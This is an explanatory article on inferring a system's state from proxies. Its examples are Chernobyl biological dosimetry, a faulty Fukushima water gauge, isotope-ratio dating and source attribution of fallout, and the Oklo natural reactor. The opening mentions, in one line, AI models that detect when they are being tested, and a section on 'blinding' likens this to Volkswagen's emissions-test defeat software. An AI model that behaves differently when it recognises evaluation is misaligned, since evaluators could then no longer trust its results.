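# Inferring a system's state from proxies when direct instruments fail

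## What is a proxy, and in what ways do direct instruments fail?

A proxy is a quantity that people measure in place of one they cannot measure. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986, doctors used the effects of radiation on plant workers' bodies to estimate how much they had absorbed, because the badges meant to record the dose had failed. Climate scientists estimate the temperature of ancient seas from the chemistry of shells. Physicists, engineers and earth scientists have long used proxies, and evaluators of artificial intelligence have begun to need them too, because some models now reach the top of the available tests or detect when they are being tested.

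The state of a system is its actual condition at a given time, such as the power of a reactor or the height of the water over its fuel. A direct instrument is a sensor or test built to measure the state itself. A proxy is a different quantity from which an investigator infers the state, using a known or assumed relation between the two.

Direct instruments and proxies are more alike than they look. Boudinot and Wilson (2020), in *Does a proxy measure up?*, point out that even a mercury thermometer registers temperature only through the expansion of the mercury. Air pressure also affects that expansion, so the maker seals the mercury in glass to shield it. The ratio of two oxygen isotopes in an ancient shell depends on the temperature of the sea where it grew, but also on the isotopes in the seawater and on the water's acidity, and nobody can go back and hold those fixed. Researchers have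 to measure them some other way, or infer them from oceans they know better, and then correct for them. Boudinot and Wilson call these outside influences confounding causal factors. On their account, an instrument removes them physically, while the user of a proxy has to remove them by calculation. A direct instrument can therefore become a proxy if the part that kept the confounders out stops working, as happened to a water gauge at Fukushima in 2011.

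Some quantities have never had a direct instrument. *Climate by Proxy*, a London Review of Books essay on climate history, includes society, the economy and the climate among them, and adds that the link between a proxy and its target may be reliable or loose and erratic. Where a direct instrument does exist, it can fail in four ways. It can run out of range, stop working, give a false reading, or work properly while someone blinds it. Each failure leaves the investigator with a different amount of information.

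### Saturation

An instrument saturates when it reaches the top of its range, so that all higher values give the same reading. In the early hours of 26 April 1986, an explosion destroyed reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. Nikolai Gorbachenko, the technician on duty for radiation measurement, had one working portable meter, and its scale ended at 1,000 microroentgens per second, or 3.6 roentgens per hour (the roentgen is an older unit of radiation exposure). The needle went off the scale everywhere. A second instrument with a far higher range burned out when Gorbachenko switched it on. He estimated that the level was probably about 4 roentgens per hour, which would have let people work for about five hours.

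The true levels were far higher. Memorial University's *Deaths due to radiation exposure during Chernobyl Disaster* estimates 5.6 roentgens per second, or about 20,000 per hour, in the worst places inside the building. That is 5,600 times the top of the scale, and an unprotected person would receive a dose that kills half of those exposed in less than two minutes there. In *First days of the Chernobyl accident*, Karpan, a nuclear safety specialist at the plant, reports measurements from a walk around the unit later that morning with a military meter. He found no more than 50 roentgens per hour at 35 to 40 metres from the reactor and up to 200 beside one of the turbines, and gives 1,000 or more for some spots on the site. Five hours at 3.6 roentgens per hour adds up to 18 roentgens. A worker would have received that dose in about five minutes beside that turbine, and in about three seconds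 in the worst places.

A needle at the top of a scale that ends at 3.6 shows that the true value is at least 3.6, but not how much higher it is. Gorbachenko's figure of 4 treated this lower bound as an estimate. Even the bound depends on how the instrument behaves when overloaded. According to Memorial University, ordinary Geiger counters lock above about a thousandth of a roentgen per second and stop registering separate decays. Some counters then drop back towards zero, and a user who does not know this will mistake a lethal field for a safe one.

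Accounts differ on how far the low readings misled the night shift. In a common version, the shift supervisor, Aleksandr Akimov, kept believing that the reactor was intact, and the staff assumed that another meter, which had arrived by 04:30, was faulty and dismissed its readings. Karpan writes that Akimov understood the accident sooner than anyone and had declared it to be of the highest category by 03:40. Karpan was a colleague who admired Akimov, and his account is second-hand because he only reached the plant after seven, but he did question witnesses that day.

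The workers' personal badges also saturated. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl*, all of them were overexposed and gave no usable estimate of dose. Doctors turned to biological dosimetry, which estimates the dose from its effects on the body. One form counts broken and wrongly rejoined chromosomes in white blood cells, since the count rises with the dose. The IAEA's *Cytogenetic Dosimetry* (2011), a manual from the UN's nuclear agency, recommends the technique for people who wore no dosimeter or whose dosimeter evidence is in doubt. At Chernobyl, the biological estimates put 41 patients at 1 to 2 sieverts, 50 at 2 to 4, 22 at 4 to 6 and 21 at 6 to 16. A dose of about 5 sieverts kills half the people exposed to it, so these estimates, unlike the badges, could separate patients who would probably survive from those who probably would not.

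But the proxy also has a limited range. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency notes that a newer method of examining chromosomes, which marks them with fluorescent dye, did not seem sensitive or specific enough for most of the later clean-up workers, who generally received much smaller doses.

### Loss of the sensor

A dead sensor gives no reading, not even a lower bound. When the tsunami of 11 March 2011 cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, the operators lost their measurements of the water level in the reactor vessels and spent-fuel pools. *A New Water-Level Indicator Applicable under Severe Conditions* (2012), from Japan's state nuclear research agency, JAEA, attributes a delay in gathering information to the blackout and proposes a gauge that can run on a battery.

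Sometimes the instrument works, but the quantity disappears before anyone has measured it adequately. Iodine-131, which caused most of the thyroid doses after Chernobyl, loses half its activity every eight days. According to UNSCEAR's *Health effects due to radiation from the Chernobyl accident* (2008), few people made reliable measurements of where it fell during the emergency. Researchers have since been reconstructing the pattern from iodine-129, a long-lived isotope of the same element.

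### A false reading

A wrong number on a working display is harder for operators to notice than a blank display. Both failures happened at Fukushima, where a working display showed a wrong number on the evening of the blackout.

The gauge on reactor 1 inferred the water level from pressure. *Analyzing reactor water level measurements in the Fukushima Daiichi 1 accident* (2023) describes the arrangement: two water-filled pipes joined the reactor at different heights, and the gauge compared the pressures in them. One pipe, the reference leg, was supposed to stay full. The pressure in the other followed the water in the vessel. If H is the height of the reference column, Δp the pressure difference, ρ the density of water and g the acceleration of gravity, the gauge displayed

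level = H − Δp / (ρg).

The formula holds only while the reference leg is full. If heat boils away a length x of that column, the pressure difference shrinks by ρgx, and the displayed level rises by x even though the vessel has gained no water.

At 21:19 the gauge showed water 0.2 metres above the top of the fuel. TEPCO, the company that ran the plant, later estimated in *Estimation of accident progression based on the data measured for Unit-1* that the real level was below the bottom of the fuel by then, and probably had been since about 19:40. The reading rose to 0.59 metres by 22:20 and 1.3 metres by half past midnight, though nobody was pumping water into the reactor during those hours. A boiling vessel with no supply cannot fill up, so TEPCO concluded that the gauge's reference leg must have been draining. The company told the public in May that the water was much lower than thought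 and that some fuel had melted and sunk to the bottom of the vessel (The Japan Times, *Reactor 1 in worse shape than thought*, 2011).

This is a problem of identifiability, which is whether the available data fit only one state or several equally well. The same pressure difference could come from a vessel with plenty of water and a full reference leg, or from a vessel with hardly any water and a drained reference leg. Reading the gauge more carefully could not have distinguished the two, but knowing that there had been no pumping did.

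Once the engineers knew what was wrong with the gauge, they could use its errors as a proxy for when the water in its pipes had boiled, and therefore for when the space around the reactor had become hot. They needed a forward model, which calculates what a proxy should read if the system is in a given state. TEPCO assumed a sequence of events, including a large steam leak between 20:00 and 21:00, computed the temperatures and boiling that would follow, and compared the resulting gauge readings with the recorded ones. The 2023 paper used a similar method with a different computer code and could also reproduce the readings, by assuming a small leak of very hot steam before about 21:15, 6.5 hours after the earthquake.

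The agreement is good evidence for the leak. Later events are less certain. Existing simulations estimate that the bottom of the vessel failed anywhere from about 01:00 to about noon on 12 March, even though they all assumed the same heat output from the fuel. TEPCO chose 06:00, partly because the gauge reading began to fall and the pressure outside the vessel began to rise at about that time.

### Blinding

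Blinding occurs when a working instrument is switched off, shielded or made to measure unrepresentative behaviour. Late in 2011 an executive of a Fukushima subcontractor had workers cover their dosimeters with lead to keep their recorded doses low. In other cases the measured system is designed to behave differently during measurement. In 2015 American regulators disclosed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test. The laboratory's analysers worked correctly, but the exhaust controls ran fully only during the test, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

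Blinding differs from other failures because it depends on what the instrument would otherwise have shown. A blackout cuts off good and bad readings alike, whereas a car manufacturer has a reason to cheat on a test only if the honest result would be bad. If a car can recognise the test, the examiner therefore learns almost nothing from a clean result, since a clean car and a cheating one both produce it.

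### From a reading to a probability

Inferring a system's state from a proxy takes four steps. The investigator lists the states the system might be in, uses a forward model to compute the data each would produce, compares these predictions with the actual data, and shifts belief towards the states whose predictions fit best. The list has to include failures of the instrument. At Fukushima, anyone who left a drained reference leg off the list would have reasoned validly from the gauge to the false conclusion that water covered the fuel.

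Occasionally one observation is enough to infer a system's state. By noon on 26 April 1986, the spectrometry laboratory at Chernobyl had found particles of nuclear fuel in every fallout sample it examined, and 17% of the radioactivity came from neptunium, an element that forms inside the fuel. Karpan and colleagues took this as proof that the core had broken open. An intact reactor under a damaged roof would be very unlikely to scatter its fuel over the site.

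Most proxies are weaker than that, and then Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift. It works with odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true) / (probability of the evidence if it is false).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. A meter that saturates at 3.6 roentgens per hour is certain to read 3.6 whether the true level is 50 or 20,000, so the ratio between those two levels is 1 and the reading is no evidence for one over the other. It only rules out levels below 3.6.

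In an invented case, engineers at a damaged plant think there is a 20% chance that fuel has melted, or odds of 1 to 4. In 1,000 such accidents, 200 would involve melting and 800 would not. Their first proxy is hydrogen in the air around the reactor, which a sensor registers in 60% of accidents with melting and 10% of those without, a likelihood ratio of 6. The sensor registers hydrogen this time, which leaves 120 accidents with melting and 80 without, so the probability of melting rises to 60%. The second proxy is radioactive caesium in the cooling water, which is found in 75% of accidents with melting and 25% of those without, a ratio of 3. If the two proxies are independent, caesium is found in 90 of the 120 accidents with melting and 20 of the 80 without. Finding it therefore raises the probability of melting to 90 out of 110, or about 82%.

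Independence here means that the two proxies' errors do not share a cause, so a false alarm from one does not make a false alarm from the other more likely. Suppose the engineers replaced the caesium test with an alarm that sounds whenever the hydrogen sensor registers hydrogen, and about one time in eight when it does not. On its own, the alarm would still favour melting by a factor of about 3. But it would be bound to sound in all 120 of the remaining accidents with melting and all 80 without, so the engineers would learn nothing from it.

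| Evidence | Odds of melting | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Hydrogen | 6 to 4 | 60% |
| Hydrogen and caesium, independent | 18 to 4 | 82% |
| Hydrogen and an alarm that repeats it | 6 to 4 | 60% |

Real pairs of proxies usually fall between the last two rows. If the second proxy still favoured melting by a factor of 1.5 once the first was known, the probability of melting would be 69%.

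At Fukushima, a second channel of the water gauge on reactor 1 came into use at 02:30 on 12 March. Until about 06:00 it showed roughly half a metre of water above the top of the fuel, while the first channel showed 1.3 metres. An operator could easily have taken the second reading as confirmation that water still covered the fuel. According to TEPCO's reconstruction, both readings were false because the reference legs of both channels ran through the same overheated space and had lost water there.

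## How can isotope ratios show what happened inside a reactor?

The radioactive material that escaped from Fukushima gave scientists evidence that did not depend on the plant's gauges. They collected the material from the sea, the soil and the air of another continent. They used its isotope ratios to work out when the reactors had stopped, how heavily the operators had used the fuel, and which reactor had contaminated which district.

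### Why a ratio survives dilution

Isotopes are forms of one element whose atoms have different numbers of neutrons. When a neutron splits a uranium-235 atom, it produces two lighter atoms, called fission products, and a few neutrons that can split other atoms. Physicists know how often each fission product appears. For example, about 2.9% of fissions lead to an iodine-131 atom and 6.2% to a caesium-137 atom.

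Many fission products are radioactive. An isotope's half-life is the time it takes for half of its atoms to decay, which is 8 days for iodine-131 and 30 years for caesium-137. The activity of an isotope in a sample is the number of its atoms that decay per second, and an activity ratio is the activity of one isotope in the sample divided by that of another.

Far from the source, the measured activity of a single isotope is hard to interpret. In *Arrival time and magnitude of airborne fission products from the Fukushima, Japan*, Diaz Leon, Jaffe and colleagues (2011) measured fission products on filters from a ventilation intake at the University of Washington in Seattle. They estimated that the air from Japan had been diluted by a factor of 100,000 to 1,000,000 in transit, and their filters caught only a small part of what arrived. Calculating the amount released from one isotope would require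 accurate values for both the dilution and the fraction caught. The ratio of two isotopes avoids this problem if the same fraction k of each reaches the detector. If the amounts released were A and B, the measured ratio is kA / kB, which equals A / B whatever k is.

The fraction has to be the same for both isotopes. Two isotopes of one element meet this condition well because they behave alike chemically, but isotopes of different elements, such as iodine and caesium, do not. The Seattle filters caught about 14% of the iodine-131 but only about 4% of the other fission products, apparently because the iodine travelled on slightly larger particles. Over 23 days, the ratio of two caesium isotopes stayed constant within the measurement error, while the ratios between different elements fluctuated from day to day.

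### A clock made of iodine and caesium

In *Deciphering the Measured Ratios of Iodine-131 to Cesium-137 at the Fukushima Reactors*, Matsui (2011) used the difference between the half-lives of iodine-131 and caesium-137 to date the end of a nuclear reaction. Suppose a reactor runs at constant power with F fissions per second, of which a fraction f(I) yield iodine-131 and a fraction f(Cs) yield caesium-137.

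The reactor makes iodine-131 at a constant rate, but the more iodine there is, the more of it decays each second. After a few half-lives the decays match the production and the stock levels off. From then on,

iodine activity = f(I) × F.

Caesium-137 decays so slowly that nearly all of it stays in the fuel. After a running time T the stock is f(Cs) × F × T atoms. An isotope's activity is its stock multiplied by ln 2 and divided by its half-life, so

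caesium activity = f(Cs) × F × T × ln 2 / (30 years).

Dividing the first by the second removes F, so the investigator does not need to know the reactor's power:

ratio at shutdown = [f(I) / f(Cs)] × (30 years) / (T × ln 2) = 240 / T, with T in months.

The ratio at shutdown is therefore about 34 after seven months of operation and 20 after twelve. Once the reaction stops, no new iodine forms and the old iodine halves every 8 days, while the caesium hardly changes:

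ratio t days after shutdown = (240 / T) × (1/2)^(t/8).

An investigator can work backwards from the ratio to estimate when a reactor stopped. If the reactor ran for 12 months and a sample from it has a ratio of 2.5, the ratio has halved three times, from 20 to 10 to 5 to 2.5. Each halving takes 8 days, so the reactor stopped about 24 days before the measurement.

The answer depends on the operating time, T. If the reactor had run for only seven months, the same 2.5 would mean a shutdown about 30 days earlier, and any factor-of-two error in T moves the date by 8 days. Taking more samples on later days does not help, because a long run with a late shutdown and a short run with an early one can produce the same falling line. The starting ratio depends on the reactor's history, which Matsui contrasts with carbon dating, where the atmosphere fixes it. The formula also treats the core as a single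 batch of initially fresh fuel, but a real core holds bundles with different histories.

Matsui could test the clock at Fukushima because the reactors' shutdown date was known. TEPCO had published the iodine and caesium activities in seawater from a monitoring post 330 metres south of a discharge channel. The ratios of iodine to caesium were close to those expected after 12 months of operation and a shutdown on 11 March, although for the first 50 days they fell slightly faster than iodine's half-life allows. Matsui suggests that this was because TEPCO discharged 9,000 tons of old waste water in early April, which contained caesium but no remaining iodine. Some water samples from elsewhere at the plant had ratios too high for this history, which could have more than one explanation.

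The same formula worked less well for air samples from North Carolina. In *Measurement of airborne fission products in Chapel Hill, NC, USA*, MacMullin, Giovanetti and colleagues (2011) got an operating time of 2.6 ± 0.2 years, whereas Matsui had found one year. The fit was very poor, and they suggest that iodine and caesium had travelled differently.

Dilution, even by a factor of a million, does not change the ratio, but a modest chemical separation can. The filters in Chapel Hill caught iodine on particles but not iodine gas, which MacMullin and colleagues put at about half of the total. Including the gas would double the ratio and reduce the fitted operating time to 1.3 years, close to Matsui's figure. But Diaz Leon and colleagues report that at other monitoring stations there was, on average, about five times as much iodine gas as iodine on particles. If the same was true in Chapel Hill,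 the true ratio would be six times the measured one, and the operating time would be about five months. The same factor of six would move an estimated shutdown date by three weeks.

### Caesium as a record of burnup

Comparing two isotopes of caesium removes most of the chemical problem and also shows a different part of the reactor's history. Burnup is the energy a fuel has released per unit of mass, a measure of how long and hard a reactor has used it. Caesium-137 comes from fission, so its quantity grows in step with burnup. Caesium-134 forms only when an atom of caesium-133, a stable fission product, captures a neutron. Fission does not produce caesium-134 directly because the decay chain that would lead to it stops at xenon-134, which is stable (National Research Council, *The Fukushima Event*, 2013).

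At constant power, the stock of caesium-133 grows in proportion to the running time T. It turns into caesium-134 at a rate proportional to that stock, so the total of caesium-134 grows roughly as T². Caesium-137 grows as T, so the ratio of caesium-134 to caesium-137 also grows as T, and at first doubling the burnup doubles the ratio. The rise slows later because caesium-134 has a half-life of only two years and some of it captures another neutron and becomes caesium-135. The ratio is a record of exposure to neutrons, like the trace elements that inspectors measure in the graphite of old plutonium reactors.

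A nuclear weapon makes almost no caesium-134, because the explosion ends before the second step can happen. In Seattle, the activity ratio of caesium-134 to caesium-137 was about 0.7. MacMullin and colleagues counted 0.070 atoms of caesium-134 for each atom of caesium-137. A caesium-134 atom is about 15 times as active as a caesium-137 atom, so that is an activity ratio of about 1.0. Both ratios clearly indicate that the caesium came from a reactor.

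The three reactors running at Fukushima on 11 March had fuel of different burnup. Nishihara, Iwamoto and Suyama (2012), in *Estimation of fuel compositions in Fukushima-Daiichi Nuclear Power Plant*, calculated what each core and storage pool should have contained, using ORIGEN2, a program that tracks the creation and loss of well over a thousand isotopes. This forward model gave caesium-134 to caesium-137 ratios of 0.94 for Unit 1, 1.08 for Unit 2 and 1.05 for Unit 3. The spent fuel had lower ratios because its caesium-134 had had time to decay. *Provenance of uranium particulate contained within Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Plant* gives 0.54 for the Unit 1 pool and 0.64 for the Unit 2 pool.

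These figures are averages over a whole core, and a few melted bundles might not have matched them. Takahashi and Yoshioka (2014) compared calculated ratios with those in samples from the plant and its surroundings, and concluded that most of the caesium came from a mixture of bundles with different histories, which supports using the averages.

### Which unit contaminated which area

Chino, Terada and colleagues (2016), in *Utilization of 134Cs/137Cs in the environment to identify the reactor units*, set out to match the contamination on the ground to individual reactors. They used a gamma-ray detector survey of eastern Japan, carried out between December 2011 and May 2012, and corrected all the ratios for decay back to 15 March 2011. They mapped 715 points, all with enough caesium to give a usable ratio.

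The ratios formed two overlapping humps with peaks at 1.09 and 1.04, close to the calculated values for Units 2 and 3. Chino and colleagues put the boundary at 1.06, in the dip between them. They assigned points above it to Unit 2, points between 1.00 and 1.06 to Unit 3, and points below 1.00 provisionally to Unit 1. Near the plant they used an unmanned helicopter survey, which was accurate enough to pick out Unit 1 but not to separate Units 2 and 3. It found a narrow strip to the north-north-west with an average ratio of 0.95.

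The isotope ratios of Units 2 and 3 differ by only about 3%, and different detectors at the same spot disagreed by 1 to 2%, so a single reading near the boundary is weak evidence. The map is stronger evidence because points with similar ratios lay together in large areas instead of being scattered at random. A detector is also about equally sensitive to the gamma rays of the two isotopes, so most of its error cancels in the ratio.

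The ratio can show which reactor the caesium came from, but not when it was released. To work out the timing, Chino and colleagues used a weather model to simulate where wind and rain would have carried the caesium from each of six large releases. They then looked for the reactor whose ratio matched the one in the ground where each simulated plume came down.

| Release, March 2011 | Where the caesium came down | Main source |
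|---|---|---|
| 12th, 15:30 to 16:00 | Narrow strip north-north-west of the plant | Unit 1 |
| 14th, 21:00 to 15th, 02:00 | Hot spots in western Gunma Prefecture | Unit 2 |
| 15th, 07:00 to 11:00 | Much of eastern Fukushima Prefecture | Unit 2 |
| 15th, 16:00 to 16th, 01:00 | North-west of the plant, then close by to the west and south | Unit 3, then Units 2 and 3 |
| 16th, 09:00 to 11:00 | Close to the plant, from west to south | Unclear from the ratio; a fall in pressure suggests Unit 3 |
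| 20th, 00:00 to 21st, 06:00 | Border of Miyagi and Iwate, then southern Ibaraki | Unit 3, then Unit 2 |

The first three rows agree with what researchers had already inferred by comparing the times of reactor events with rises in radiation nearby. Unit 1, for instance, exploded at 15:36 on 12 March, just as the first release began. The caesium ratio does not depend on those timings, so the agreement is good evidence for both methods. The findings in the fourth and sixth rows are new and have less outside support. The method failed in the fifth row because earlier plumes had already contaminated the same ground, and the ratio could not separate the layers.

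Mixing is a more general difficulty. Chino and colleagues could identify only the larger contributor where two reactors contaminated the same place. A mixture can also have the same ratio as caesium from a reactor that was not involved. If 79% of the caesium-137 at some spot came from Unit 2 and 21% from Unit 1, the ratio would be 1.05, the same as for Unit 3. Chino and colleagues considered such mixtures unimportant, partly because so few places had ratios near that of Unit 1. The scarcity of those places rules out large areas of nearly pure Unit 1 caesium, but it does not rule out smaller amounts mixed with caesium from Unit 2.

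A second ratio can separate cases that the first cannot. Snow and colleagues (2016), in *Fukushima Daiichi reactor source term attribution using cesium isotope ratios*, measured the ratio of caesium-135 to caesium-137 in rice, soil, mushrooms and soybeans collected 100 to 250 kilometres from the plant. Caesium-135 has a half-life of about 1.3 million years, so its decays are too rare to count easily. The team instead separated the caesium chemically and counted its atoms in a mass spectrometer. The ratio south-west of the plant was consistently 0.376 ± 0.008.

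That is about 10% above the value for the core of Unit 2. According to *Radiocesium-bearing microparticles found in dry deposition fallout samples*, the core held a calculated 26.7 kilograms of caesium-135 and 79.5 kilograms of caesium-137, or 0.34 atoms of caesium-135 for each atom of caesium-137. When Snow and colleagues plotted the caesium-135 ratio against the caesium-134 ratio, the samples looked like a mixture from Units 1, 2 and 3.

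Chino and colleagues attribute contamination in the same general region to Units 2 and 3, and say that Unit 1 contributed little to land in eastern Japan. The two accounts are compatible if Unit 1's share was small, since Chino and colleagues' method would miss it. They also mention soil samples from the Kanto region, south-west of the plant, with caesium-134 ratios of 1.00 to 1.04. A little caesium from Unit 1 would explain why these ratios are below the values for Units 2 and 3, but so would a small error in the calculated inventories. Snow and colleagues ask for more samples, especially from air filters with known dates, which would catch each plume before it mixed with the next on the ground.

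Other measurements show that the caesium-135 ratio varied from place to place. In *135Cs activity and 135Cs/137Cs atom ratio in environmental samples*, Yang, Tazoe and Yamada (2016) found an average ratio of 0.334 in old leaves collected soon after the accident. This is much closer to the ratio for Unit 2 than to the ratio in the samples from the south-west. They also ruled out the spent-fuel pools as a notable source. In *Spatial pattern of plutonium and radiocaesium contamination*, Dunne and colleagues found more variation between samples than old fallout from weapons tests could explain, which is evidence against using a single ratio for the whole accident.

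A particle that formed inside one reactor carries only that reactor's caesium, so analysing individual particles avoids the problem of mixing. *Structural and compositional characteristics of Fukushima release particulate material* compared particles from two areas near the plant. Those from the north-west had caesium-134 ratios below 1, as expected from Unit 1, and those from the south-west had ratios above 1, which the paper attributed to Unit 3. *Isotopic ratios of uranium and caesium in spherical radioactive caesium-bearing microparticles* measured several caesium isotopes in one particle. The results ruled out Unit 1 and the pools but did not distinguish between Units 2 and 3.

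The caesium-134 method will not work for much longer, because 96.5% of that isotope had decayed after ten years. Caesium-135 will last, and researchers already use it to separate older sources. *Disproportionately High Contributions of 60 Year Old Weapons-137Cs* used its ratio to caesium-137 to distinguish weapons-test fallout from reactor caesium in Bavarian wild boar.

### Evidence from an isotope that was missing

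The Seattle filters were also informative because they lacked iodine-133, which has a half-life of 20.8 hours. In a running reactor, iodine-133 is about twice as active as iodine-131, but it decays much faster. After shutdown, the ratio of their activities falls by half roughly every 23 hours, and after a week it is below 0.02.

The first filter to catch fission products came out 7.6 days after the earthquake. Diaz Leon and colleagues found plenty of iodine-131 on it but no clear signal from iodine-133. If the reaction had stopped only three days before, iodine-133 would have been nearly a quarter as active as iodine-131 and easy to detect. From the detector's sensitivity, they calculated with 95% confidence that the reaction had ended at least 5.7 days before the filter came out. Another filter, removed 9.5 days after the earthquake, raised the minimum to 8.1 days.

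The absence of iodine-133 is informative because the detector picked up iodine-131, whereas a dead sensor would have detected neither isotope. Comparing the two also avoids the chemical problem with the iodine-caesium clock, since both are iodine.

Diaz Leon and colleagues conclude that the reactors shut down successfully at the time of the earthquake, though their limits allow the reaction to have continued for up to about 1.4 days afterwards. The limits do exclude reactors that were still running normally when the material escaped. According to a weather model, air from the plant took five or six days to reach Seattle. If the reaction had continued until the release, the later filter would have held at least four times the detectable amount of iodine-133. The filter could not show anything that happened in the reactors after the air left Japan.

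Other short-lived isotopes found with the iodine-131 narrowed down the source further. Tellurium-132 has a half-life of 3.2 days, and both it and iodine-131 would have decayed long ago in old spent fuel, so the main source had to be fuel from a reactor that had been running recently.

Some elements were also missing entirely. The Seattle group detected only iodine, tellurium and caesium, and the Chapel Hill group found none of the neptunium, ruthenium or cerium that had spread from Chernobyl. Both groups inferred that the material had escaped mainly in contaminated steam, not as fragments of fuel. At such a distance, however, a substance can be present in amounts too small to detect. *Isotopic signature and nano-texture of cesium-rich micro-particles* later reported traces of uranium in particles from Fukushima, with about 0.029 atoms of uranium-235 for each atom of uranium-238. The natural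 ratio is 0.0073, so the uranium came from reactor fuel, and a little of that fuel had escaped.

### A reactor with no instruments

At Oklo, in Gabon, deposits of uranium ore sustained chain reactions about two billion years ago. Everything known about how these natural reactors operated comes from proxies. Scientific American's *The Workings of an Ancient Nuclear Reactor* (2005) traces the first clue to 1972, when a worker at a French fuel plant found that uranium-235 made up 0.717% of a sample instead of the usual 0.720%. Further checks suggested that about 200 kilograms of the isotope were missing from the mine.

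Fission products in the Oklo ore explained its missing uranium-235. *Oklo reactors and implications for nuclear science* (Davis, Gould and Sharapov, 2014) sets out the evidence from neodymium, a metal with several stable isotopes. Natural neodymium is 27% neodymium-142, an isotope that fission doesn't produce. In one Oklo sample the share was only 1.4%, so about a twentieth of the neodymium was natural and fission had made the rest. After researchers subtracted the natural part and corrected for neutron capture, the proportions of the remaining isotopes matched those known from fission.

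Uranium ore cannot sustain a chain reaction today because it contains too little uranium-235. But that isotope decays about six times as fast as uranium-238, so two billion years ago it made up 3% or more of natural uranium, about as much as in the fuel of modern power stations. The reaction also needed groundwater, which slowed the neutrons so that they split more atoms. Researchers estimated from the amount of uranium used up that the reactors had released about 15 gigawatt-years of energy. They estimated from the fission products of plutonium, which has a half-life of 24,000 years, that the reactors had run for about 150,000 years, so the average power was only about 100 kilowatts.

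An average does not show whether the reactors ran steadily or in bursts. Meshik, Hohenberg and Pravdivtseva (2004), in *Record of Cycling Operation of the Natural Nuclear Reactor*, answered this question for one reactor using a slice of rock 3 by 4 millimetres. They used a laser to release gas from tiny spots in the rock and measured its isotopes of xenon, an unreactive gas. Most of the xenon was in grains of aluminium phosphate, which contained no uranium, and it had a much smaller proportion of xenon-136 and xenon-134 than ordinary fission gas.

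The explanation depends on when each isotope forms. Most fission xenon begins as tellurium or iodine, which decays into xenon. Xenon-136 starts to appear about a minute after fission, xenon-134 after about an hour, and xenon-132 and xenon-131 after some days. Xenon-129 takes millions of years. While the reactor was hot, xenon escaped as soon as it formed, so the rock lost most of the early isotopes. The atoms that would become the later isotopes were still tellurium and iodine when the rock cooled. Growing phosphate grains took in these atoms and then trapped the xenon they decayed into.

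Meshik and colleagues also considered whether the lighter and heavier atoms had separated because they moved at different speeds. Relative to xenon-132, that would have removed twice as much xenon-136 as xenon-134, but the measured pattern was different. The predicted factor of two comes from the mass differences, since xenon-136 is four mass units heavier than xenon-132 and xenon-134 is two units heavier.

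To work out the timing from this pattern, they built a forward model with two unknowns: how long each burst of fission lasted, and how long the rock then took to cool enough to hold xenon. Only one pair of values reproduced both the ratio of xenon-131 to xenon-134 and the ratio of xenon-132 to xenon-134. The reactor had repeatedly run for about 30 minutes and then stopped for about 2.5 hours.

The model's two unknowns were fitted to two ratios, so those ratios cannot also test it. A third ratio, of xenon-129 to xenon-134, could have tested the model, but it did not fit. The model predicted about 1.5, and the measured value was 0.95. Meshik and colleagues reconciled them by assuming that 37% of the iodine-129 had later leaked out of the grains. This is plausible, since iodine-129 has a half-life of 16 million years and dissolves in water, but they chose the figure to make the ratio fit. The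 Scientific American article, a popular account of the same work, overstates the agreement by reporting that all the xenon isotopes gave much the same answer.

Other samples give some support for the length of the pauses. Davis and colleagues describe a calculation published in 1990 by the chemist Paul Kuroda, who used xenon from uranium grains in several of the reactors and obtained pauses of 2.5 to 3 hours. However, his calculation assumed that the reactor ran for much longer than it paused, while Meshik and colleagues found the reverse. The half-hour figure for the bursts comes from a single reactor zone, and Davis and colleagues only assume that it is typical of the others.

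Even an approximate cycle length favours one explanation of why the reactors never exploded. Some researchers had proposed that neutron-absorbing impurities controlled the reaction, which moved slowly along the ore as neutrons destroyed the impurities. Others proposed that heat from the reaction boiled away the groundwater, which stopped the reaction until the rock cooled and water seeped back. Geysers boil dry and refill over a similar period of minutes to hours, and Meshik and colleagues concluded that water had controlled the reactor.

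## Why can the same isotope data support rival accounts?

Scientists can measure an isotope ratio accurately and still disagree about what produced it. A ratio identifies a single state only if the investigator has considered every possible source of the isotopes and knows what happened to them before they reached the detector. Matsui's iodine-caesium clock worked well for seawater near Fukushima but gave baffling results for other water at the plant.

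### Iodine in a pool of old fuel

Reactor 4 at Fukushima was not running when the earthquake struck. Its fuel had been in a cooling pool for about three months, long enough for iodine-131 to halve 11 times. Matsui calculated that the ratio of iodine-131 to caesium-137 should be at least 2,400 times lower in this fuel than in the reactors that had been running, which put it below 0.001 by 12 April. TEPCO sampled the pool water that day and found 220 becquerels of iodine-131 and 93 of caesium-137 per cubic centimetre (a becquerel is one decay per second). The ratio was 2.4, slightly above the range of 1.3 to 2.1 expected for the reactors that had been running.

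Matsui considered two explanations. Fallout from the neighbouring reactors might have landed in the pool, or some of the stored fuel might have melted and briefly restarted a chain reaction. A short burst of fission leaves no time for caesium to build up, so its products start with the highest possible ratio:

[f(I) / f(Cs)] × (30 years) / (8 days) = 630.

A little of this fresh material, mixed with old caesium from the stored fuel, could produce a ratio of 2.4 or almost any other low value. The heat from such a burst would not have revealed it either. Matsui calculated that a reaction releasing enough energy to boil about two tonnes of water could have produced all the iodine in the pool. The pool held about 1,500 tonnes of water, which the stored fuel was already heating.

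But fallout could easily have supplied the iodine too. Corrected for decay back to 11 March, the iodine in the pool was only about five millionths of the amount Matsui gives for a reactor core. Three damaged reactors nearby were releasing iodine, so fallout was the likelier source from the start.

Matsui kept the restart hypothesis open because the iodine-to-caesium ratio in the Unit 3 pool was 0.079 on 8 May, compared with 0.24 in the Unit 4 pool. Fallout of uniform composition would have given both pools the same ratio. But a threefold difference is weak evidence for a chain reaction, because the air filters in Seattle separated iodine from caesium by about that much. The ratio in the Unit 4 pool also fell at the normal rate for iodine-131 from mid-April, so no new reaction had started there after that.

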